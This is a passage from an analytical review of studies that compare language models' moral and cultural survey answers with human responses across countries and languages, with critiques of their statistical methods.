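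The design also limited how far the model could reproduce national differences. Twelve Latin American populations took the survey entirely in Spanish and seven Arab ones entirely in Arabic, so the model has essentially one set of answers for each group. English makes up 86% of the model's score for Kenya, so that score is mostly the same as Britain's. If Kenyans and Britons disagree about homosexuality, the model cannot match both. This could explain some of the weaker agreement outside the West, but not a poor match in a country whose language is spoken mostly there. The limitation is realistic, because a Kenyan who asks a chatbot in English may get the same answer as a Briton.

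### Asking about a named country

Naming the country removes this limitation. In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer the MFQ-2. The human answers came from 90,802 people (Dolan, 2026, *Scientists tested AI's moral compass*). The researchers reweighted these answers to match each country's population by age and sex.

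The study tested several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and repeated every question ten times. With 36 statements and 48 countries, each model gave 17,280 answers, so the total of 103,680 corresponds to six model versions.

The models overestimated overall moral concern (how strongly people endorse the questionnaire's six values) in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western ones such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They overestimated care and authority in Western countries, and underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Westernized ones. Across all six values, the models were furthest from people in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa, measured by the same kind of straight-line distance as the misalignment score.

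Zewail says large language models portray people in less Western nations as "less morally concerned than they actually are" (UMass Amherst, *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, 2026). Aksoy found a similar pattern in models' own answers, with all four models giving higher scores for care and loyalty in English, French, Spanish and Russian than in Arabic, Chinese, Farsi and Japanese.

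The first experiment varied only the country, so the errors might have come from asking in English. To check, Zewail and colleagues surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. They then prompted the models in those languages, changing the language and the country together. Dolan reports that the models still underestimated the moral values of non-Western populations. English prompts therefore can't be the whole explanation, though prompting in other languages may have reduced the bias.

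Zewail and colleagues again found large errors for non-Western populations using a different theory of morality, Morality-as-Cooperation, and data from 63 countries in 29 languages. The theory divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favors and being brave.

In these experiments, the models estimated other people's answers rather than giving their own, so the results are most relevant to researchers who want to replace survey respondents with a model. Zewail argues against this practice.

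Some of the apparent gap in moral concern could also come from how people answer surveys. Agreeing with any of the 36 statements in the MFQ-2 raises a score, so in a country where people readily agree with survey statements, all six averages will be higher, whatever people value. A model that didn't account for this habit would still predict the answers badly, but it would be less wrong about people's morals than it appears. The habit can't explain the whole gap, because the models overestimated some values and underestimated others.

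Mohammad Atari, who co-wrote the study, says the models may be more accurate for countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. This would fit the idea that people under censorship write less of what they think. But countries with a free press also tend to be richer and more Western, so press freedom may not be the cause. Atari attributes the errors to the training data and the later training that makes chatbots acceptable to users, but the study did not separate their effects.

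Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, used the same questionnaire but had six models answer as a person from each of 19 countries, changing only the country's name. The models were a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and each answered 50 times per country.

The figures Münker published don't support the paper's conclusion that the models represent Western populations better than non-Western ones. Averaged over the six models, the gap between model and human answers was 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones. South Africa had the smallest gap (1.24), while Ireland (1.96) and New Zealand (1.77) had larger gaps than Egypt (1.54). Japan had by far the largest gap (2.97), which is consistent with Aksoy's results.

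Münker describes these gaps as average differences on a scale from 1 to 5, but the gap for Mistral 7B in Egypt is 4.79, and an average difference on that scale can't exceed 4. The gaps may be totals over the six values. The ranking of countries can still be informative, but the figures don't show how many points a model was off.

Münker also concludes that models flatten moral differences between countries, but the evidence varies by model. Changing the country made a statistically significant difference to only two of Mistral 7B's 36 answers, compared with 21 of Llama 3.1 8B's and 34 of Qwen 2.5 7B's. Qwen 2.5 7B's answers were also the closest to people's overall, and Mistral 7B's were the furthest away. A significant difference shows only that the country's name had some effect, which could be in the wrong direction.

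The two studies therefore disagree about Africa, even though both used the MFQ-2 and named the country. The disagreement could come from the different models, the different human samples, or the task, since one study asked models for estimates and the other asked them to role-play. Zewail and colleagues' study is the stronger evidence for the claim that models misjudge non-Western populations more, because it had far more respondents and repeated the test with new people and another questionnaire.

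### How a high correlation can hide a poor match

*EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) reports the most favorable headline figure. It tested 20 models on 19 WVS questions about what is justifiable, in 55 countries, and on eight moral questions from a 2013 Pew Research Center survey of 39 countries. The prompts were mainly in English, and only the country's name changed between populations. Mohammadi and colleagues told the model to recall a country's norms on a topic, reason about whether people there would find the behavior acceptable, and give a score from −1 to 1. They averaged five such scores for each question.

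On the WVS questions, the correlation with the survey answers was 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus, 0.89 for GPT-4o and 0.67 for o1-mini, the lowest-ranked model. Mohammadi and colleagues found that the average correlation was 0.82 for Western regions but 0.61 for non-Western ones. Correlations were lowest for Sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East.

The overall correlation can be high despite such gaps because it pools all the countries and topics. Each of the 1,045 country-topic pairs, such as divorce in Egypt or bribery in Japan, counts as one data point. People in most countries condemn theft and terrorism much more than divorce, so a model's answers can correlate well with the surveys if they reflect the differences between topics, even if they reflect little of the differences between countries.

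The invented figures below show how this works. A score of −1 means people consider the behavior never justifiable, and 1 means always justifiable. The model gives the same four answers for every country.

| | Theft | Bribery | Divorce | Homosexuality | Correlation with the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.00 |
| Country B | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.00 |
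| Country C | −0.9 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.8 | 0.52 |
| Model, for every country | −0.9 | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | |
| All 12 human answers | | | | | 0.80 |

The correlation over all 12 answers is fairly high, at 0.80. But on homosexuality, the model's answer is 1.2 points away from that of people in Country C, more than half the length of the scale. The model's answers also don't reflect the differences between countries.

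The best that such a model could do depends on how much of the variation in human answers comes from the topics. If a model gives every topic its worldwide average and ignores the country, its correlation with the human answers is

*r* = √(variation between topics / total variation)

If differences between topics make up 81% of the total variation, this model scores 0.90, the same as Claude 3 Opus. Claude's answers may well have captured more about individual countries than this model's do, but the overall score can't show that. A better test would check, for each topic separately, whether the model ranks the countries correctly. Eriksson and colleagues did this for everyday norms, with different models, and found far lower correlations.

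Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that global averages "can mask local gaps". They cite *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) for the related point that models can correlate highly with surveys while losing cultural diversity.

The regional gap may come partly from using correlation as the measure. In Country C, people condemn all four behaviors, so their answers vary little from topic to topic. When answers vary less, errors of the same size lower the correlation more. If people in some non-Western regions judge most of the topics severely, models would have lower correlations there even with equally good estimates. The gap is probably at least partly real, though, since Vicario and colleagues also found larger average differences between models' and people's answers outside the West, and those differences do not depend on how much the answers vary.

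Mohammadi and colleagues scored "don't know" and refusals as 0, the middle of the scale, which adds some uncertainty to their results. If many people in a country refuse to answer a question about homosexuality, that country will look more tolerant than the people who answered were, and a model that estimated their views correctly would lose points.

### Changing the language and the country

Wedgwood and colleagues tested the most recent models in this group, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They first changed only the language, then also named the country. Naming the country usually improved agreement with the human surveys most when the prompt asked for a prediction, though the improvement varied by country.

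GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B all improved most for Jordan when asked to predict people's answers. Their improvements for Egypt, India, China, Kenya and Colombia were also among the largest. The improvement was small for Western countries. GPT-5.4 moved only 0.010 closer to people in Britain and 0.025 closer to Americans, compared with an average of 0.114 for the three Arab countries. Qwen's predictions for Britain, Canada and the United States were further from people's answers than the answers it gave when simply asked in English.

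The score measures improvement, not how closely a model's final answers match people's, so it doesn't show that the models represent Jordanians better than Britons. Wedgwood and colleagues suggest that Western countries needed smaller and more selective changes. A model can improve its answers for Jordan just by making them more religious, but knowing that people are religious is less useful for distinguishing Canadians from Americans.

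The results by topic support this explanation. All four models improved clearly on questions about religion and science, and GPT-5.4 ranked countries by religiosity in roughly the right order. Questions about democracy and trust in institutions were harder. GPT-5.4 greatly overestimated trust among people in India and failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China reported. It also predicted that Argentines and Colombians would be more optimistic about science than the world average, but they were less optimistic.

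Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages: Jais for Arabic, YandexGPT for Russian and Airavata for Hindi. None improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini when asked for predictions, and Jais moved slightly away from Arab respondents, by 0.022 on average. YandexGPT did better in role-play, where it gained 0.020 for Russia, compared with 0.012 for GPT-5.4.

These results are weak evidence about whether training on a language helps. The three models are much smaller than the leading ones, and each score measures change from the model's own English answers. If a model trained on Arabic text already gave English answers closer to those of Arab respondents, it would have less room to improve when asked in Arabic.

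The study also provides little evidence about low-resource languages. Of its seven languages, only Hindi is low-resource by Kazemi and colleagues' cut-off. The sample includes Kenya, but the comparison uses Kenyans whom the WVS interviewed in English.

### What people prefer to read

People may still like a model's answers even when those answers vary too little. In *Lessons Without Borders?*, Wu and Piper (2026) asked people and models for the moral of a story. They chose plot summaries of 14 novels, one from each of 14 countries with different main languages, and machine-translated each summary into all 14 languages. Three people each wrote a moral for every version, for a total of 588.

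Seven models did the same task. In the main experiment, the prompt described the reader as a native speaker of the language from the matching country, so language and country varied together. Wu and Piper used software that turns sentences into numbers representing their meaning to measure how similar two morals were.

People in the 14 language groups also chose between pairs of morals for five of the stories, making more than 2,100 choices in total. People preferred GPT-4o's morals to human ones in every condition. When both morals came from people, readers slightly preferred those written by someone from their own country and language, but whether the moral had been written for the right story mattered much more.

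On average, the morals that GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced were closer to a person's moral than the morals of two people who spoke the same language were to each other. A model can achieve this by giving the typical answer, without knowing how readers in different countries differ. If people's morals are scattered around a common theme, a moral that states only the theme will be fairly close to all of them. In the simplest case, the average squared distance between two people's morals is twice the average squared distance from one person's moral to the center.

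GPT-4o's and Gemini's morals also varied less across languages than people's did. For one story, some form of "justice" appeared in 12 of GPT-4o's 14 morals and seven of Gemini's. Writing the prompts in each language made Gemini's morals more varied and GPT-4o's less so, but both remained more uniform than people's.

Wu and Piper interpret the uniformity of GPT-4o's morals across languages as cultural flattening, but most of the human variation may have nothing to do with culture. The average similarity between morals from people in different language groups was 0.42, and sharing a language raised it by only 0.011, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of GPT-4o's uniformity could arise because all its morals came from one model, while each human moral came from a different person. Measuring how much a model's morals vary when it answers repeatedly in a single language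 would help separate the two explanations.

Wu and Piper used GPT-4o and Gemini to label each moral with any of ten basic values from a standard psychological theory. The models' morals expressed the widely shared values of security and benevolence more often than people's morals did, and rarer values such as power and hedonism less often. GPT-4o labeled 36% of human morals as expressing none of the ten values, compared with under 3% of the models' morals. This difference may partly reflect the labeling method, since language models may recognize values more easily in sentences written by other models. Human morals in the study included "Fate takes strange paths", which is harder to classify than praise for courage or sacrifice.

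## Whether wording or language changes the answer

Most of the studies above ask a model each question in only one wording per language. If the model answers differently in Swahili than in English, the language may be the cause, or any rewording might have changed the answer. Translating a question always rewords it, so researchers can separate the two explanations only by also rewording the question within each language.

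*Self-consistency* is the extent to which a model gives the same answer when someone repeats or rewords a question. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) notes that framing and question order affect people's survey answers too, but argues that changes that preserve a question's meaning should not drastically change a model's answers. If they do, the answers are an unreliable guide to the model's values.

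The invented figures below show how to test for a language effect. Each is the percentage of dilemmas in which a model spares the younger person, for five wordings of the same dilemmas in each language.

| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74 | 62 | 70 | 78 | 66 | 70 |
| Swahili | 58 | 70 | 62 | 74 | 66 | 66 |
| German | 46 | 38 | 50 | 34 | 42 | 42 |

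A study using only wording 1 would find that the model favors the young 16 points more in English than in Swahili, while a study using only wording 2 would find that it favors them 8 points more in Swahili. The average gap is 4 points, and its standard error (the typical chance error in such an average) is also 4, so these figures are no evidence of a difference between English and Swahili. The gap between English and German is at least 20 points in every wording, which is too large and consistent for wording to explain.

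### Five paraphrases of each dilemma

Jin and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of their trolley prompts and tested them in 14 languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer, Yoruba and Uyghur. To save computing costs, they ran only two models, Llama 3 8B and 70B. At least four of the five paraphrases led to the same choice in 75.9% of cases, compared with the 37.5% expected from coin flips. Any two paraphrases of a dilemma led to different choices about 19% of the time. The larger model was more consistent.

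They also report *Fleiss' kappa*, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance. If *P* is the share of pairs of answers that agree, and *P*ₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (*P* − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters because a model that picked the same side 90% of the time, regardless of the dilemma, would still agree with itself in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of pairs. The average kappa in the trolley study was 0.56, which is moderate by a common rule of thumb. With 81% agreement, that kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 57%.

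This check measures how often individual choices change, but the study's conclusions are about preferences, which are averages over many choices. If rewording changes 19% of the choices about age, the age preference could shift by 19 points if all the changes go the same way, or not at all if they split evenly. Jin and colleagues don't report the direction of the changes, and they don't compare the spread across paraphrases with the spread across languages. The two Llama models were also among the four least sensitive to language out of 19 models, so the check provides little evidence about models such as Gemma 2 9B, whose answers varied most.

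### Language and wording in the same experiment

In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) made the missing comparison for political questions. They gave five models the Political Compass test in English, Spanish and French. The test uses 62 statements to place respondents on an economic and a social axis. They asked every question four times, then repeated the exercise with independent translations and with paraphrases in all three languages.

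In this test, differences between the languages remained when the wording changed, but the size of particular shifts, and sometimes their direction, depended on the wording. A single wording therefore gives a poor estimate of the effect of language. Switching from English to Spanish or French reversed the order of four or five of the ten pairs of models, although some of those pairs were nearly tied.

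Other political studies that Levy Yeyati and colleagues review disagree about how much language matters. Helwe and colleagues (2025) used machine translations of the same test in 33 languages and found that changing the language moved models about two and a half times as far as assigning them a different nationality. Weeber and colleagues (2026) used 239 statements from voting-advice websites in five Western European languages and found significant differences on only a few issues.

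In *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) tested models on 8,000 questions covering more than 300 topics. The models' answers were fairly consistent across paraphrases and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese, but less consistent on controversial topics such as euthanasia than on uncontroversial ones such as Thanksgiving. The result may not hold for moral dilemmas in low-resource languages such as Swahili, because moral dilemmas are more like the controversial topics and none of the four languages tested is low-resource.

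The effect of wording also depends on the type of question. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), models' scores on a values questionnaire varied by 9.3% across five versions of the prompt, but their decisions about concrete scenarios varied by only 2.5%. A model whose answers are stable under paraphrasing may still answer differently in other settings. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B express a preference between two countries in formats such as a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. Changing the format shifted the preferences far more than paraphrasing the instructions did.

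### Separating the dilemma's language from the reasoning's

When language changes a model's answer, the change could arise as the model reads the dilemma or as it reasons about it. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning separately, using English and Chinese.

One study used 847 conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas rewritten in the same style. In one story, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. One model's answer was against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese.

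Thirteen models judged the dilemmas with the story and the reasoning in the same language. Nine of them also judged English stories while reasoning in Chinese, and Chinese stories while reasoning in English. The invented percentages below illustrate why these mixed-language conditions are necessary. They show how often a model condemns the person's behavior.

| | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
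|---|---|---|
| English dilemma | 42 | 34 |
| Chinese dilemma | 40 | 30 |

A test that always matches the two languages yields only the 42 and the 30. The 12-point gap could come entirely from the dilemma's language, entirely from the reasoning's, or from both. With all four figures, the contributions can be calculated:

effect of dilemma language = ½(|40 − 42| + |30 − 34|) = 3

effect of reasoning language = ½(|34 − 42| + |30 − 40|) = 9

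In the real data, changing the language the model reasoned in shifted the rate of condemnation by an average of 7.16 percentage points on the Reddit dilemmas, while changing the language the dilemma was written in shifted it by 3.46. On the Chinese dilemmas, the shifts were 6.88 and 3.34. Li and colleagues describe the effect of reasoning language as about twice the variance, but these figures are average shifts, not variances.

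Changing the dilemma's language reversed about as many individual verdicts as changing the reasoning language did, and clearly more for four models on the Chinese dilemmas. The reversals from changing the dilemma's language must have largely canceled each other out, while reasoning in Chinese tended to make verdicts more lenient.

Changing only the reasoning language reversed 19.3% of verdicts, almost exactly the rate at which verdicts differed between two paraphrases in the trolley study. The two studies used different models and dilemmas, so the match may be a coincidence, but it shows that a reversal rate of this size alone is not evidence of a language effect. The consistent shift toward leniency is better evidence, because random changes would not tend in one direction.

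It is less clear that the language itself caused the leniency. The researchers told models that they were native Chinese speakers who think only in Chinese, which assigns a persona as well as a language. When the researchers told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, the effect shrank but did not disappear. The Chinese reasoning was also about a quarter as long, and shorter reasoning was associated with milder verdicts. Some models did not reason in English when instructed to. Among those that mostly did, the ratio on the Chinese dilemmas fell from about 2.1 to 1.6. Translation quality is an unlikely explanation, since the ratio was 2.3 when Google Translate replaced the original translators.

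Li and colleagues also estimated how much weight each model gave to considerations such as care, loyalty and authority. The ranking of these considerations barely changed between conditions (an average rank correlation of 0.88), but the overall harshness of the verdicts changed more. A model's verdicts could therefore move closer to or further from those of Chinese speakers with little change in how it ranked the considerations.

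### Shifting verdicts without a baseline

*One Model, Many Morals* reports broader shifts between languages. The study translated two English collections of moral scenarios into Chinese, German, Hindi, Spanish and Urdu, and had seven openly available models reason in each language before deciding whether an action was permissible. Verdicts in English, German and Chinese tended to be similar, while those in Hindi and Urdu differed from them.

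Explanations in Hindi and Urdu also relied more on duty and divine command, while those in English and Spanish relied more on consequences and social agreements. In Chinese and Urdu, scenarios with more words about authority were more likely to be judged impermissible. In German, Spanish and Hindi, scenarios with more words about care were more likely to be judged permissible.

Not all of these results fit common ideas about the cultures. Sanctity, for instance, influenced verdicts more in English than in Hindi or Urdu. The paper attributes such mismatches to training data and the models' own abstractions, and warns against treating them as a community's values.

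Models scored highest in English and had the most trouble with Hindi and Urdu. But those scores measure agreement with the labels in the original English datasets, so a lower score in Hindi could reflect a misunderstanding or a judgment that Hindi speakers would share. Mistranslation is a less likely cause, because a check found that the translations preserved the meaning. Even a paraphrase that keeps the meaning can change a verdict, though, and the main analysis compares translations with one another, not with a second English wording. Some of the difference between languages could therefore come from wording.

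### The case against survey-based tests

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, question whether surveys can measure a model's cultural leanings. They took 180 questions with human answers from 15 countries and changed only the order of the options or the form of the model's reply (a number or words). These changes often shifted the model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

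Leaving out a neutral option can even create a preference. When GPT-4o had to choose between lives in different countries on a four-point scale without a neutral option, it valued some nationalities above others. On a five-point scale that included one, it chose "no preference" in every comparison. Most trolley studies also force a choice, so they could create preferences in the same way.

Khan and colleagues also tried to make models answer like people from particular countries. With a standard prompt, the gap between the models' answers and human answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between different countries' answers. An optimized prompt with examples cut the ratio to 1.94. Part of the remaining gap may come from comparing a model's single choices with national averages, which are naturally less extreme.

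The objection to generalizing from a few issues applies to people as well as language models. Grouping countries by one or two cultural dimensions gave nearly random results compared with grouping them by all six, in both the human data and the models' answers. This is a reason to avoid short questionnaires for either.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, compare noise and signal directly. For each model and question, they calculate

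noise-to-signal ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

Here σ_seed is the standard deviation across repeats of the same prompt, σ_prompt across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture across models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences being measured, which happened in 49 of 117 valid combinations of model and question. Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B by 2.4 units on a map of the world's cultures, comparable to the distance between countries.

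The test is strict because it adds the two kinds of noise, even though independent errors partly cancel. It also compares models with each other, so failing it makes a ranking of models unreliable but does not rule out a bias they all share. Nguyen and Ahmad confirmed one such bias, the familiar Western lean. With neutral prompts, all ten models they could place landed in the self-expression half of the map.

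Libovický's tests showed that the choice of sampling method can reverse a conclusion, but he also raises a problem that better sampling won't solve. Setups that brought a model's average answers closer to people's tended to make the links between its answers less humanlike (a correlation of −0.39 across his tests). He also points out that surveys rely on the assumption that people's answers reflect how they behave, and nothing guarantees this for a model. A model that endorses equality in a questionnaire may still write text that conflicts with it.

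### What better questions can fix

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that some of these failures come from how researchers ask the questions. They used 36 questions about family and gender roles, with human answers from national samples in 32 countries, and 144 moral scenarios rated by Americans. In one condition, a model answered each question 500 times. In another, it estimated once what proportion of people would choose each answer. The table gives the total variation distance from the human answers, where 0 is a perfect match.

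| | Repeated answers | Estimated proportions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, family questions, all countries together | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, family questions, all countries together | 0.55 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5, American moral scenarios | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Qwen 3 32B, American moral scenarios | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Models tend to repeat themselves, so 500 answers from one model vary much less than answers from 500 people. The estimates avoid this problem. Qwen benefited least from them and gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios. It did better when asked for the average and the spread instead.

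Dillion and colleagues also reexamined a claim by Schröder and colleagues (2025) that models fail when researchers reword moral scenarios. Some of the reworded items made little sense, such as one about rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. People found the reworded items more confusing than the originals and disagreed more about them. Models' errors were also larger on these items, by 1.08 points on a scale from −4 to 4. Adjusting for confusion and disagreement reduced the difference to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

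With 30 pairs of scenarios, the analysis could easily miss a real difference of that size. It is also correlational, since nobody rewrote the confusing items to see whether agreement improved. When Dillion and colleagues wrote 72 clearer variations of their own, the models' ratings still correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95. Those variations changed the moral content as well as the wording, so they test whether models follow a change in meaning, not whether their answers stay the same when only the wording changes.

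The gains from asking models for proportions are a good answer to the complaint that models can't represent disagreement, but only a partial answer to Khan and colleagues. Dillion and colleagues didn't test changes of format, and their prompts were in English. The gains are also in how well a model predicts people's answers, not in the choices it makes itself.

### Which earlier results this weakens

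Wording effects cast the most doubt on small differences measured with a single wording. When Wedgwood and colleagues changed only the language, agreement shifted by an amount that ordinary rewording could also produce. The odd groupings in the trolley study, such as Dutch with Hausa, may likewise reflect unstable answers more than anything models learned about those languages.

Aksoy's ranking of four models is also less certain. Repeating the questionnaire 100 times measures the randomness in a model's replies, but any distortion from the wording affects every run, so the statistical tests make the differences between models look more certain than they are. Aksoy's claim about training data depends on that ranking, so it needs support from other studies.

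Findings are more reliable when they hold across several ways of asking. Eriksson and colleagues tried three prompts with each of four models, and all 12 combinations understated the differences between societies. They also asked about four societies in each of four languages. Using the local language sometimes made the models' estimates differ more between societies, but it didn't consistently make them more accurate. The results of Zewail and colleagues are also relatively secure because they held up in repeated tests.

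Unstable answers can also hide a real correlation, because noise in the scores for each language pulls it toward zero. Jin and colleagues found no general link between agreement and a language's number of speakers. But if wording accounted for half of the variation in their scores, a true correlation of 0.5 would show up as about 0.35.

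## Does agreement rise with the amount of text in a language?

If Aksoy is right, models should agree more with speakers of languages that have more text. Kazemi and colleagues compared GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o with 29,590 WVS respondents in 21 country-language pairs and found that the models did make more errors in languages with fewer websites. The trolley study found no link between agreement and a language's number of speakers. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies ranked languages differently and gave models different tasks.

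### Errors and websites in 21 languages

Kazemi and colleagues asked each model 94 questions on subjects such as religion and immigration. They used the survey's wording in the local language and told the model to answer as a citizen of the country, with a number on the survey's scale. They averaged three replies to each question and counted an error if the result differed from the average human answer by at least half of that human average. A language's error rate is the percentage of the 94 questions on which the model made an error.

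OpenAI has not published how much text in each language these models learned from. As a stand-in, Kazemi and colleagues used each language's share of the world's websites, which runs from 0.0001% for Hausa and Shona to 49.7% for English. They fitted a straight line:

error rate = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(number of websites)

The line accounted for 72% of the variance in error rates for GPT-4 Turbo (a correlation of −0.85) and 44% for GPT-4o (−0.66), so the number of websites left more than half of GPT-4o's variance unexplained. Error rates were more than five times as high in the languages with the fewest websites as in those with the most.

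These percentages are imprecise because they are based on only 21 languages. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 44% runs from about 10% to 72%. The languages also fall into two clusters: 13 have at least 0.2% of websites, seven have 0.0025% or less, and only Hindi lies in between. A line through two clusters mainly shows that the clusters differ, so it is weak evidence that errors fall steadily as text increases. The seven languages with the fewest websites come from Myanmar, Kenya, the Philippines, Tajikistan, Ethiopia, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Other differences between these countries and places like Germany, Japan and South Korea could produce the same line.

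The link between agreement and the number of websites in a language differed between GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, although the website counts were the same. The gap in error rates between low-resource and high-resource languages was about 10 percentage points smaller for GPT-4o, partly because it did better in low-resource languages and partly because it did worse in some high-resource ones, notably American English. Kazemi and colleagues suggest that OpenAI used new kinds of data for GPT-4o and relied less on scraped websites.

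On most subjects, error rates were similar in low-resource and high-resource languages, but the models did worse in low-resource languages on security, ethical values and political culture. The security questions include how often robberies happen in the respondent's neighborhood, which depends on local conditions rather than values. Part of this gap may therefore reflect how much information the models had about life in the countries where these languages are spoken.

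### What counts as an error

The rule for errors is stricter when the human average is low. On a scale from 1 to 10, it works like this:

| Human average | Model answers that count as errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1, or anything from 3 up |
| 4 | 2 or below, or anything from 6 up |
| 8 | 4 or below |

When the average human answer is 2, a model's answer counts as an error if it is one point away, but when the average is 8, it has to be four points away. An answer above 8 can therefore never count as an error, because the scale stops at 10.

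The score therefore depends on which end of the scale has the low numbers. Suppose 1 means that homosexuality is never justifiable and 10 means that it always is. If people average 2 and the model answers 4, the gap is 100% of the human average, which counts as an error. If the scale were reversed, the same answers would be 9 and 7, and the gap would be 22%, which would not count as an error.

This could exaggerate the link with websites. In many countries with low-resource languages, people condemn homosexuality and abortion more strongly than people in the West, so their average scores are at the low end of the scale, where the rule allows the least error. A model that was two points too permissive everywhere would be counted as wrong in the least tolerant countries but not in the most tolerant ones.

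Kazemi and colleagues also tried other cut-offs. The link with websites was weaker at 10% of the human average, where GPT-4o had high error rates in nearly every language, and strongest at around 60%. So the languages differed more in how often the model was badly wrong than in how often it was slightly wrong. But every cut-off was a percentage of the human average, so none removes the bias against countries with low averages.

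An earlier version of Kazemi and colleagues' analysis is more reassuring, because errors also seem to have fallen as a language's web presence rose. That version converted all the questions to a scale from 1 to 10 and counted gaps of three points as errors. They abandoned it because the type of answer scale affected the error rate. Dividing each gap by the length of its scale and averaging the results without a cut-off would at least treat both ends of a scale alike.

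### The languages they removed

The link between agreement and the amount of text weakened when Kazemi and colleagues removed English, Spanish and Portuguese. They suggest that when a language is spoken in several countries, text from all of them improves agreement. Their Spanish speakers were Peruvians, for example, but most Spanish text comes from elsewhere. Sahu and colleagues found that a few places account for a disproportionate share of the cultural content in training data, and note that Spain is better represented than Spanish-speaking countries in the Americas. If text from Spain helps a model answer like a Peruvian, the benefit can't come only from learning Peruvian norms.

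Another, simpler explanation is that removing English, Spanish and Portuguese takes out three of the six languages with the most websites, and removing points from one end of a range usually weakens a correlation.

Kazemi and colleagues left Mandarin out of their main analysis, partly because the survey in China had omitted 18 of the questions. They were also concerned about the quality of Chinese text. They cite reports that the vocabulary GPT-4o uses to break up Chinese text contained many phrases from spam, pornography and gambling sites. They add that censorship and state media shape what appears online, and that large Chinese platforms don't share their data with outside developers.

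The missing questions are a good reason to leave Mandarin out, but the argument about quality is harder to accept, because Russian, Farsi and Vietnamese stayed in the sample even though Russia, Iran and Vietnam also censor the internet. In the earlier analysis, Mandarin had also produced more errors than its number of websites predicted, so leaving it out probably made the link look stronger. If the argument about quality is right, it also counts against the idea that quantity alone matters. Kazemi and colleagues cite Yang and Roberts (2021), who trained word representations on two Chinese-language encyclopedias and found that democracy and elections had more negative associations in the representations from the censored Baidu Baike than in those from Chinese Wikipedia.

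### Why the trolley study found no link

Jin and colleagues correlated each model's misalignment scores in different languages with the number of people who speak each language. A clearly negative correlation would have meant better agreement in languages with more speakers. Across 19 models, the correlations ran from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was statistically significant.

The number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a language has. Hindi speakers make up 4.3% of the world's people, but only 0.04% of websites are in Hindi. Across the 22 languages in Kazemi and colleagues' table, including Mandarin, the number of native speakers has a correlation of only about 0.42 with the logarithm of web share. Jin and colleagues also used the number of speakers without taking its logarithm, so a few very large languages, such as Chinese and English, heavily influence the result, while the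 difference between 300,000 and 30 million speakers hardly affects it.

The null result still provides some information. Suppose text affected trolley agreement as strongly as it seemed to affect GPT-4o's survey errors, and the number of speakers mattered only through text. The expected correlation would then be

0.42 × (−0.66) ≈ −0.28

With 107 languages, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.19 only about one time in twenty, so a true correlation of −0.28 should have shown up in most models. But if wording accounted for half of the variation in the scores, the expected correlation would shrink to about −0.20, which a study could easily miss. It would shrink further if the number of speakers and the amount of text are less closely related across all 107 languages, which include small European ones with a lot of text for their size. The null result is therefore evidence against a very strong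 link between amount of text and agreement in trolley dilemmas, but it doesn't rule out a moderate one.

The correlations may also count languages spoken in several countries more than once. Their published p-values are consistent with about 150 data points, more than the 107 languages studied.

Jin and colleagues' scores for individual languages are more useful, though they list only 11. The scores are for Llama 3.1 70B, and lower scores mean better agreement. English, the language of half of the world's websites, scored 0.58, the same as Icelandic. Spanish had the worst score at 0.68, Hindi scored 0.51, and Luxembourgish had the best at 0.37. In this small selection, agreement didn't rise with the amount of text.

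The two studies also differ in ways that have nothing to do with measuring text:

| | Kazemi and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Answer as a citizen of a named country | Make a choice, with no country named |
| Human answers | Random national samples | Visitors to a website |
| Wording | The survey's own translations | Machine translation |
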